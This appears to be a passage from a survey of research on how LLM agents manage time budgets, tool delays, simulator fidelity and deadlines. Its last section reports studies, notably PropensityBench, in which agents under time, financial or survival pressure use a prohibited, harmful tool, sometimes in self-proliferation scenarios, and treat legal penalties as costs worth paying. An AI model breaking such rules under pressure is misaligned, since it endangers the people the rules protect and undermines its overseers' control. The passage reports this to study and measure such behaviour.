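Prices are usually fixed in advance, but delays vary, so an agent needs to know how likely a tool is to finish in the time left, not just its average delay. Suppose an agent has 70 seconds left. Its fast tool takes 10 seconds and is right 70% of the time. Its slow tool is right 95% of the time but takes 30 seconds on half of its calls and 90 on the other half. Although the slow tool's average delay is only 60 seconds, an agent that calls it and waits has a 47.5% chance of getting a right answer before time runs out, which is worse than using the fast tool. If the agent instead stops waiting after 40 seconds and then uses the fast tool, its chance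 rises to 82.5%.

The model's own speed varies too. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of 8 or 56 requests. In bursts of 8, 79.2% of answers with reasoning arrived within 45 seconds, compared with only 1.4% in bursts of 56. The answers were hardly any longer in the larger bursts, but the processor generated each one at about half the speed. Answers without reasoning, which were only seven tokens long, always arrived in time.

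An agent can also read a price once and rely on it for the rest of the task, but the time left changes as the model writes. The harness therefore has to keep supplying new readings or give the model a clock it can check.

### Controlling and estimating running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether current agents can control how long they work. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to research projects, and removed the original time limits. They asked each of three agents to work on each task "for a full" period, such as 5 minutes. Every task had three versions with different periods, each usually four times as long as the one before. The periods ranged from 1 minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time but could not see the timer that measured them, and all ran at their highest reasoning setting.

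The table counts a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested period. The typical error is the factor by which the running time differed from that period.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
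| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It followed these requests more closely on open-ended tasks, such as optimization contests, where there is always something left to improve. On those tasks, the fitted trend implies that when asked to work sixteen times as long, it worked about eight times as long.

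One of Fable's overruns suggests that a model can run over because it has to ask for the time and may ask too late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

The difference between the agents comes mainly from the models. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, Fable was on time in 1% of runs. Astra was on time in 27%, compared with 61% in Codex on the same tasks, so the harness or the different provider they used for the swapped models also had some effect.

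These results are only indirect evidence about deadlines. Stopping early breaks an instruction to work for a full hour, but it would be acceptable under a one-hour limit. Running over is more worrying, and on the shortest request for each task, Fable did so 79% of the time and Sol 91%. But an instruction to work for the full period gives an agent a reason to err on the long side, so the agents might run over less often under a strict limit.

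An agent that ends on time has not necessarily used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. Near the end of the run, Astra was still improving its result or running a necessary job in 11 cases and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Across all the tasks, Astra scored higher when asked for the longest time than when asked for the shortest on 23% of tasks, the same on 64% and lower on the rest. More time should rarely make a result worse, so the decreases are probably due to chance, and some of the increases probably are too. Time did matter on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

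To decide whether a slow method fits its budget, an agent has to predict how long the method will take. When asked how long a task would take, each of the three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes. When no duration was requested, their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6. Most of the forecasts were too high, which could lead an agent to reject a slow method that it had time for. But the forecasts were for whole tasks, and an agent might be better or worse at predicting the delay of a single tool.

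The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken when they could see its transcript. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, recorded tool durations and other cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' to about 2.6. Most of the large errors for Sol and Astra were on short science questions. The agents therefore seem to work out elapsed time from records and have little sense of it otherwise. This part of the study covered 23 tasks per agent.

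### Negotiating against a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studies negotiation under a strict deadline. Two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. The simulation deducts the time the model takes to write each message, plus 0.4 seconds per word to imitate speech. Both agents know this rule, but they have no clock. In one version they learn the limit only at the start, and in the other each message also begins with the number of seconds left.

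With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. GPT-4.1 did best of the ten model configurations tested, reaching a deal in 44.7% of negotiations without the countdown and 72.0% with it. The improvement was statistically significant in five of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never reached a deal in more than 3.7% of negotiations, so its main problem may have been the negotiation itself.

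GPT-5.1-chat-latest could negotiate, since it reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, even with only five messages. The timed negotiations without a countdown lasted 6.7 messages on average, so the agents usually had enough turns to agree but did not make concessions soon enough. Their average message was 93 words long and took 37 seconds of simulated speech. The countdown shortened the average message only to 87 words. Its main effect was to raise the share of offers that agents accepted from 0.6% to 4.5%.

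In another version, each message began with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. The reminder did not include the time left, yet it increased the number of deals more than the countdown did. The agents may have had trouble using a number of seconds to make a decision, in addition to any trouble keeping track of time. Constant reminders to hurry suit a test that counts deals, because haste carries little penalty there, but they could do harm in a task where an agent should use most of its time before settling for a quick answer.

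Sehgal and colleagues later told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in a new set of runs from May 2026.

| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown shown | Agent estimates the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |

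The instruction helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than a real countdown did, but did not help GPT-5-mini. These are all older models, and Astra's results in AgentTime suggest that some newer ones handle time much better. But AgentTime's agents could check a clock, while the negotiators without a countdown had to infer the time from the conversation.

Reasoning also used up time that the agents needed for bargaining. Without a countdown, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31.3% of negotiations with reasoning off and in none with it on. It wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, so time ran out after very few offers.

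### Noticing that an old result is out of date

Reusing an earlier result is faster than any tool call, but the result may be out of date, depending on how much time has passed and how quickly the facts change. For example, an agent that looked up a bridge's reopening date and length last month might need to check the date again, but not the length.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how agents choose between reusing an earlier tool result and calling the tool again. Their test set, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation contains a tool result and ends, after a short, medium or long gap, with a question that the agent could answer from that result. For live stock orders these gaps are about 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours, and for an airline's baggage rules about 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. For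 each case, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

The score averages two rates: how often the model calls the tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answers directly when they did not. A model that always calls, or never does, therefore scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but no model scored above 65%.

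Most models made more tool calls of both kinds when given timestamps, including the ones people thought unnecessary. Stating the length of the gap made little difference, so arithmetic with dates was not the main obstacle. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar gaps. They may treat the number of messages as a rough measure of how much time has passed. The Qwen3 models seldom considered the time, since fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A prompt with examples of when to call again helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most others.

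TicToc uses simulated timestamps rather than a running clock, and its tool calls cause no delay. The only penalty for an agent that checks whenever it is in doubt is lower agreement with the human judges. The scores therefore measure whether models notice that information has aged, but not whether they would wait for fresh information if the delay counted against them.

### What a faster model gains

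Ma and colleagues used the Timely-Eval benchmark to test how tool delays affect the value of a model's speed. They had six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, play four text adventure games on the same hardware. Each action took effect at once or after a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds. In Detective, with no delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 14- and 32-billion ones because it made more moves. In the other three games, the largest model had no clear advantage under the same conditions. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games. The three smallest models scored lower than larger ones at every delay, so their extra moves did not make up for poorer choices.

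This matches the arithmetic above, but it could have happened without any of the models adapting to the delay. A model that always played the same way would also make more moves when it wrote faster.

In Timely-Eval's machine-learning tasks, the agent writes a program that trains a small predictive model, and the harness runs it. Larger language models sometimes wrote more elaborate programs that ran past the time limit. A tool's delay can therefore depend on what the agent asks it to do, and an agent short of time could give the tool less work.

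The trading simulation from the first section, in which slow responses reduce an agent's profit, has a companion test where models play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. The best balance between speed and quality differed between the two tests. The researchers built a controller that chose how large a model to use and how precisely to store its numbers, since lower precision makes a model faster but can make its answers worse. The controller raised the win rate in the game by up to 80% and the daily return in trading by up to 26.52%. These gains are evidence that speed can be worth a loss of quality, but because the controller worked from outside the model, they don't show whether an agent could have made the same choice itself.

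### When the best answers arrive late

A slower model can be the better choice even when time is short, because the slower answers may be worth the wait. Barazandeh and colleagues compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answers directly and one that can reason first. The task was to judge simulated laboratory samples from a few noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample earned about zero.

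When lateness had no consequences, reasoning reduced the average gap between the model's score and that of the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057 points. Most of the gap in direct mode came from requesting more measurements when the model should have accepted the sample. The prompt gave the cutoff and the duration of each action, but the model had to work out that there was no time for anything more. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from recognizing that time had run out.

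In a second experiment, the model could only accept or reject each sample, and the researchers compared its recorded response times with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. About 45% of the reasoning mode's answers would have met the deadline. On average, these answers were worth 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while late answers were worth 0.25 points more. Given the number of answers in each group, late answers accounted for about 86% of the total gain. The reasoning mode let the model decide whether to reason, and nearly all the on-time answers contained no reasoning.

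At the 2.1-second deadline, the direct mode scored 0.048 points per decision and the reasoning mode 0.023. In a repeat with 300 new samples, the reasoning mode came out slightly ahead, but the difference could be chance. The late answers were again worth more, so that finding is more certain than which mode is better at this deadline.

The prompt in this experiment had allowed 60 seconds, which gave Haiku no reason to respond faster. A later check tested Haiku's reasoning mode and Claude Opus 5.5 with both this prompt and one that stated the real deadline. Stating the real deadline changed the value delivered by an estimated 0.02 points at most, so the models may have adapted little to it, although the data do not exclude a somewhat larger effect.

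In a comparison of several Claude models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard decisions, the best choice changed with the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning scored highest, with 0.284 points per decision. Opus 5.5 scored only 0.047, although its answers would have been worth 0.454 if all of them had counted. From 4 seconds on, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did best, and from 10 seconds the standard version did almost as well. Like the controller in the trading test, a system designer could use such figures to pick a model for a known deadline.

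### What agents do with extra time

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. Each agent worked in a sandbox with several published specialist models, and had to find a suitable one and write the code to run it. Running code took up most of the time. The main experiment used three Qwen3.5 models, varied the time limit, instructions and other settings, and ran every combination five times.

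More time helped the agents submit an answer but did not always improve it. The researchers measured how much of the gap the agent closed between the language model's score alone and the specialist model's score. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered this share by 6.7 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.0 points for the middle one, and raised it by 2.5 points for the largest. Some of the decline arises because weak attempts that would have run out of time at 5 minutes can finish with the longer limit and count towards the average. The smallest model's decline disappeared among settings where at least three of five runs finished under every limit.

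When agents had to estimate galaxies' distances from images, those without extra guidance did worse with 20 minutes than with 5, possibly because they continued with a wrong approach. Agents with instructions for loading and calling the specialist model did better with 20 minutes, which suggests that extra time helped when the agent knew enough to use it. Those with a full recipe got the same result at every limit. Runs averaged 3 to 8 minutes, depending on the task, so many agents with 20 minutes left much of it unused.

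Claude Sonnet 5 was far more sensitive to the limit, which mattered more than any other setting Wiedmann and colleagues varied. For all the Qwen models, the amount of guidance mattered most.

One task came close to a choice between a fast method and a slow one. It had 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, which the Qwen models could answer directly with about 97% accuracy. The sandbox also contained an astronomy model that was only 67% accurate and took extra work to run. The agents used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Three of the four versions of the prompt named this model or explained how to use it, but almost all the agents without a hint used it too. In a similar test with medical questions, every run used the weaker specialist model, and the best run scored 49%, compared with 94% for the language model alone. The agents apparently assumed that a specialist model would be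 better, and spent time on it without comparing its answers with their own.

### Being fast, knowing the time and changing the plan

Suppose three agents have 60 seconds to find out when the bridge reopened, and all answer after 50. The first writes quickly and would have taken 50 seconds under any limit. The second checks a clock and sees that it has 10 seconds left, but would have done the same without it. The third chose a keyword search because it had only a minute, and would have used deep research if given an hour. All three have the same share of on-time answers, but only the third chose its tool to suit the budget.

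An experimenter can distinguish the third agent from the others by changing the limit while keeping the task the same. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this, and Astra's running time closely tracked the time requested. But a longer running time is weak evidence of a better plan, since an agent can fill the time by sleeping or rechecking its work. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agents' stopping points changed with the number of permitted actions, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

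Another part of Timely-Eval tested whether models shorten their work when they have less time. Ma and colleagues measured how long each model normally took to solve a problem, then allowed 75% of that time and gave the models a timer they could check. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the five models without special training finished 30% to 33% of the problems in time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they finished 18% to 48%. Even these low rates may overstate how well the models adapted, because solving time varies between attempts and a model that ignored the limit would sometimes finish in time by chance.

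DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every problem but finished only 33% of the AIME problems and 43% of the GPQA questions in time. It mostly failed to shorten its work enough. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8% of the GPQA questions but finished 48% of them in time, partly by reasoning less. How often an agent checks the timer is therefore a poor measure of how well it manages its time. An 8-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained with time limits finished just over half of each set.

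In the negotiations, agents acted differently when reminded to act with urgency, even though the reminder didn't include the time. Adding timestamps in TicToc didn't make models' calls much more selective. To learn whether an agent chooses well under a deadline, an experimenter therefore has to look at which action it takes and whether that action changes in the right direction when the time left changes.

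### A fast and a slow tool on one clock

None of these studies lets an agent choose between a fast and a slow tool for the same job while one clock runs. The agents in AgentTime could use quick or slow methods, but the researchers did not fix the speed and accuracy of each option, so there is no correct choice to compare theirs with. Timely-Eval gives each agent one set of tools and changes the delay for all its game actions together. Fast and slow models are compared in the trading test and the laboratory decisions, but software or the experimenter chooses between them.

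Barazandeh and colleagues also tried a rule that avoids choosing between the two modes. The software requests a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time, uses the reasoned answer if it arrives before the deadline, and otherwise uses the direct one. On recorded answers at five deadlines, the rule did slightly better on average than the better single mode at each deadline, by 0.0077 points per decision, but it cost 1.78 times as much as the reasoning mode alone. A live test at the two shortest deadlines was inconclusive. The approach suits cases where the extra money matters less than the time, and where the two requests don't slow each other down.

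A direct test of the choice could use the earlier pair of tools, where the fast one takes 10 seconds and the slow one takes either 30 or 90. Leaving aside the time the model needs for writing, an agent with 100 seconds left should call the slow tool and wait. With 70 seconds left, it should call the slow tool with a timeout that leaves enough time to call the fast one if needed. With 20 seconds left, it should use only the fast tool. An agent that hurries regardless of the time left would do the same thing in all three cases. Running the test with and without a visible countdown would show whether a wrong choice came from not knowing how much time was left or from not acting on it.

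## Cheap and accurate simulators in scientific work

Simulations in physics and engineering make the choice between a fast tool and a slow one easier to study. The same program can often run at low resolution in seconds or at high resolution in hours, and researchers can measure the computing time and error of each setting.

### Screening, confirming and correcting

*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) defines *fidelity* as the degree to which a simulator reproduces real-world behaviour. A low-fidelity simulation might divide a metal plate into fewer cells than a high-fidelity one, or leave out part of the physics.

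The standard multi-fidelity method is to run a fast, coarse simulation on every candidate and a slow, accurate one only on those that look best. Suppose an engineer has 100 designs for a heat sink, a coarse simulation takes one minute, and an accurate one takes five hours (the numbers are invented). Accurate simulations of all the designs would take 500 hours. Coarse simulations of all 100 and accurate ones of the best five would take less than 27 hours.

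This works only if the best design is among the coarse model's top five. If the coarse model overestimates every temperature by 3 degrees, the ranking doesn't change. But if it ranks designs with thin fins too low, the engineer may discard the best design without running the fine simulation on it. Random errors can have the same effect. In a simulated advertising task, *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rigid elimination schedule could permanently discard the best option after one unlucky low-fidelity sample. Low-fidelity screening helped most when the budget was small.

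A few expensive runs can also correct the cheap model's bias. A common form of correction is

*f*<sub>fine</sub>(*x*) = *ρ* × *f*<sub>coarse</sub>(*x*) + *δ*(*x*),

where *ρ* rescales the cheap result and *δ* is a learned discrepancy that can differ from one design *x* to another. *LABO* (2026) uses this formula with a language model's estimate as the cheap source and a real experiment as the expensive one. To decide when to pay for an experiment, it compares the uncertainty in *δ* with the total uncertainty. When most of the uncertainty is about the discrepancy, more cheap estimates can't remove it.

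### Choosing how finely to simulate

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can choose a suitable fidelity for 12 simulators of heat, fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the model sets one parameter, such as the number of grid cells or the size of the time step, and the result has to meet a low, medium or high accuracy requirement. The model is instructed to keep computation low but to treat accuracy as the main goal.

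Cao and colleagues measured compute by counting the main arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so the hardware and the model's writing speed don't affect the result. For heat flow along a rod, the count is the number of cells times the number of time steps. The time step shrinks with the square of the cell width, so doubling the number of cells quadruples the number of steps and multiplies the count by eight. For one simulator, a plasma code called EPOCH, they had to use wall-clock time, and they reported its results separately.

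The other 11 simulators provide 2,643 tasks that allow the model one attempt and 2,304 that allow up to ten. In the latter, the model receives the error and the accumulated cost after each run.

The benchmark for a single attempt is the least computation used by any passing setting that the researchers found by searching. For repeated attempts, it is usually the total computation used by a *parameter scan*, a simple program that starts with a coarse setting and refines it by a fixed ratio until two successive runs agree closely enough.

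| Model | Success, one attempt | Cost relative to cheapest passing setting (successes) | Success, up to ten attempts | Cost relative to scan (successes) | Cost relative to scan (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 2.6× | 80.8% | 1.5× | 1.18× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 2.6× | 66.1% | 2.7× | 2.08× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 2.3× | 77.1% | 1.5× | 0.91× |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 2.6× | 67.7% | 1.7× | 0.98× |
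| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 5.0× | 70.6% | 2.3× | 2.89× |

With one attempt, the models' average success rate fell from 64% at the lowest accuracy requirement to 39% at the highest. With up to ten attempts, it fell only from 73% to 71%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of the excess computation in single attempts is reasonable. A model that is unsure should choose a finer setting than it expects to need, because a setting that is too coarse fails, while one that is too fine still succeeds but uses more computation. The passing setting that uses the least computation is known only in hindsight. But some choices went far beyond reasonable caution. In one EPOCH task, a model used 1,000 particles per cell where 10 would have been enough, so the simulation used about 200 times as much computation as necessary.

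Cao and colleagues conclude that models should call a scanning program instead of searching by trial and error. The comparison favours the scan somewhat, because the researchers removed the tasks it could not solve. Also, when failed tasks are included, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B used slightly less computation than the scan, but they left 23% and 32% of the tasks unsolved. The recommendation seems right for these models, provided that the scan chooses its own starting point. Starting the scan from a model's guess raised success by 8.6 percentage points over the model's own trial and error, but it also increased computation, because the guesses were often much too fine.

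Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next one, had a similar success rate to the language models. At low accuracy, the language models had a higher average efficiency score, 2.13 against 1.05, where 1 matches the scan and higher is better. Most of this difference comes from one simulator, for steady heat flow in two dimensions, on which the language models scored 16.81 and Bayesian optimization scored 6.13. Without it, the averages are 0.66 and 0.55.

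### Stopping too late and refining too little

In one recorded run of a fluid-flow task, the model's first simulation met the accuracy requirement using 2.7 million operations. The model then doubled the resolution five times to try to improve the result, and the last simulation failed. By then it had used 40.6 billion operations, about 15,000 times as many as the first simulation.

In a heat-flow task, the error had to be at most 0.0003. On its fourth run, the model tried a cell width of 0.025 and got an error of 0.000307. It then tried widths of 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, and finally wrote that 0.000307 met the requirement. The recorded costs imply that 0.025, 0.0245 and 0.0248 all produced the same grid of 41 by 41 points, so the model ran practically the same simulation three times.

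The reference solution used a width of 0.01. Even a single run at 0.0125 takes about 130 million operations, more than twice the 57 million that the model used for all eight of its runs. The model kept making small runs that could not succeed when it needed one much larger run, much as GPT-5.4 did with its searches in the EcoAgent-Bench question about the comics brand.

These computation totals also leave out the finer simulations used to check the accuracy of the model's own. In the heat-flow example, the checks took more than ten times as much computation as the runs that counted, so a real user who had to run the checks would need much more computation than the totals show.

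Other mistakes seem to come from defaulting to the same value. For example, the parameter beta controls how a flow solver handles sharp changes such as shock waves. Llama 3 70B set beta to 1.5 in all 134 of its cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 117, although the reference value was 1.0 for 87% of these questions.

On a smaller set of tasks, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples of earlier runs raised its success rate with one attempt from 47% to between 64% and 75%. With up to ten attempts, the examples lowered its success rate from 64% to between 46% and 53%, possibly because the model stayed close to the values in them. Asking GPT-5 to reason more made no consistent difference.

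### Working systems with several fidelities

Three 2026 papers each describe one working system that combines fast and slow simulations. None is a controlled comparison of ways to choose between levels of fidelity.

*GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an agent that designs particle detectors. Its four tiers of simulation have relative costs of 1, 5, 50 and 500. The lowest tier uses a fast approximation of the detector's response, while the highest tracks particles through the material along with the light they produce. The language model chooses the tier. It starts with the lowest by default and moves up when it judges that the task needs more detailed physics. It may also move up after a failed physics check. It does not calculate whether the extra accuracy is worth the cost.

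Hill and Ryoo did not measure the quality of these choices, and their demonstrations ran mostly at the two most computationally intensive tiers. All 42 tool calls in two design tasks ran successfully, but this does not show whether a less intensive simulation would have been enough. In one task, a cylindrical muon detector produced a pion energy resolution of 1.93, compared with 0.04 and 0.18 for two flat designs. GRACE noted the odd result but did not run another simulation to investigate it.

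A simulation that takes a lot of computation can also be far from reality if its inputs are wrong. GRACE's simulation of the ProtoDUNE neutrino detector gave a light yield of about 653 photoelectrons per MeV, but Hill and Ryoo cite a measured value of 1.9. The simulation used 75 photomultiplier tubes, whereas the real detector collected light with guides and traps.

In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 adjusts 12 parameters until a simulated universe has the same clustering of matter as a target. Each full simulation takes hours of processor time. The model also has a free low-resolution probe that takes seconds but covers only five of the parameters and leaves out the effects of galactic winds and black holes. According to the prompt, a wrong value for the strength of clustering can imitate these missing effects, so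 a good match on the probe doesn't confirm that the parameters are right.

The model decides when to use the probe. It used the probe mainly early in each run, to narrow down the five parameters, and later relied on full simulations. This order is sensible, but the prompt had recommended it. Over 20 runs, the agent needed a median of 8.5 full simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimization. The agent also had the simulator's code and a guide to each parameter's effects, both of which Bayesian optimization lacked. Tirapongprasert and Ho did not test the agent without the probe, so the probe's contribution to the saving is unknown.

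*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. The assessment has up to four stages: normal operation, equipment failures, the grid's stability after a fault, and a screening test for weak grids. Fixed rules determine which stages run. The first always runs, the second runs if the user has enabled it, and the last two also require that the new connection uses an inverter, as solar plants do. The language model interprets the request and selects a tool. The rules don't take into account how uncertain the earlier results are.

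With DeepSeek-V3, the agent selected the right tool in 84% of 50 test scenarios. This score measures whether the agent started the right kind of study, not whether the study used the right fidelity. During development, another model, DeepSeek-R1, was asked how much load one point on the grid could take and answered about 127 megawatts without calling a tool. The simulated limit was 3.9 megawatts. Shamseldein then added a rule that sends such questions straight to a capacity search. In a later test with eight capacity questions, both DeepSeek models called the search even without the rule, so the test could not show that the rule was necessary.

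### When cheap feedback stops helping

*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for switching from a cheap source to an accurate one. The rule applies to a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly tests options of unknown value, here using either source for each test. The cheap source is biased, but its bias may shrink with use, for example because someone recalibrates it with the new data.

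Statistical uncertainty and bias limit what the learner knows after *n* cheap tests of an option. The statistical uncertainty, *G*(*n*), comes from random noise. The average bias has a known upper limit, *B*(*n*).

1. For each option, it calculates the highest plausible value according to each source. For the cheap source this is the average result plus *G* plus *B*, and for the accurate source it is the average plus *G*. It keeps the lower of the two.
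2. It selects the option for which this value is highest.
3. If *G* for the cheap source is still at or above a threshold *γ*, it makes another cheap test.
4. If *G* is below *γ*, it checks whether a limited number of further cheap tests would reduce *B* by a worthwhile amount. If so, it makes another cheap test.
5. Otherwise, it pays for an accurate test.

In step 4, the extra cheap tests can together cost no more than one accurate test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheap test costs 1 and an accurate one costs 50, so up to 50 extra cheap tests are allowed, and that the smallest worthwhile reduction in *B* is 0.02. After 100 cheap tests of an option, *G* falls below *γ*. If *B*(*n*) is 2/√*n*, it is now 0.200 and would be 0.163 after 50 more tests. This reduction of 0.037 is more than 0.02, so the algorithm continues with cheap tests. After 20 more, the remaining 30 could reduce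 *B* by only 0.019, so the algorithm switches to the accurate source. If the bias were constant, the algorithm would have switched after the first 100 tests.

Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm on choosing the best of four prompts for a language task. The cheap source was a weak model's judgement, with a bias they set by formula. The accurate source checked the correct label and cost 500 times as much. They measured regret, which is the cost of each test multiplied by how much worse the tested prompt was than the best one. Average regret over 200 runs was 4,023 with the full algorithm, 5,201 without the extra tests in step 4, and 5,083 with only the accurate source. In this test, then, the cheap source brought no clear benefit without the extra tests.

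To use the algorithm, a scientist must specify in advance how large the bias can be and how quickly it shrinks, and may not know either for a new simulator. Many simulators also don't improve with use. A coarse simulation on a fixed grid has the same bias however often the agent runs it, so step 4 would never justify another run.

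## Time pressure and forbidden shortcuts

An agent that hurries usually risks a wrong answer, but sometimes it risks breaking a rule because only the slow option is permitted.

### Inaccurate shortcuts and forbidden ones

Suppose the agent that looked up the bridge's reopening date now has to announce the reopening on the city's website by noon. City rules require an engineer's sign-off, which takes two hours, but the publishing tool has an option to skip it. Skipping it would put drivers at risk, and neither the agent nor the user has the authority to accept that risk for them, so it would be a violation even if the bridge turned out to be safe. Using a keyword search instead of deep research is different because the user who set the budget bears the risk of error.

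An ordinary shortcut is worth taking when the time it saves is worth more than the errors it is likely to cause. If a designer treats a rule the same way, by setting a penalty *K* for breaking it, the agent should break the rule whenever finishing on time is worth more than *K*. A real prohibition removes the action from the agent's options, however important the deadline is. The agent then picks the best remaining option, even if it has to miss the deadline and report why.

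*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing chatbots that had to follow environmental regulations. It found that stating the penalty for a violation can lead models to treat a legal obligation as a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the law.

### A broken tool and a prohibited one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources). In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools, either of which would complete it. The prompt prohibits one tool by name and describes the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the system behind the tool is at fault. The agent can therefore finish the task only by using the prohibited tool, and the correct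 outcome is to leave the task undone.

Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure, such as time, money or threats to the agent's own survival. Each kind has five components, each with intensity levels from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic). The runs use levels 1 to 9. The agent first has up to 12 turns without pressure. If it doesn't use the prohibited tool, it receives 12 increasingly forceful messages, with up to 12 turns after each. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the prohibited tool at any point.

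The components of time pressure are how close the deadline is (from more than six months to less than an hour), the losses that delay would cause, how urgent the task is, the extra resources on offer and how often the agent must report progress. The paper's appendix classes cuts to the allotted time as a different kind of pressure, the loss of resources, but its summary table lists memory in that category instead.

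| Model | Misuse before any pressure | Misuse by the end, all six kinds | Misuse by the end, time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
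| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

In more than 99% of scenarios, the models correctly identified the prohibited tool as off limits when asked. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between text answers and actions in two small models, which refused requests when they could only write text but broke rules on the same prompts when they had working tools. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the prohibited tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

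### How much of the rise comes from the deadline

Time pressure had no special effect in PropensityBench. Across the six kinds of pressure, average misuse ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial pressure, with time pressure in between. Much of the rise in misuse under pressure may therefore come from what all six share: a tool that keeps failing, repeated demands to finish, and messages from increasingly senior senders. The six kinds may also overlap. In one abridged run in the paper, the messages combine an approaching deadline with a falling chance that anyone will detect a violation.

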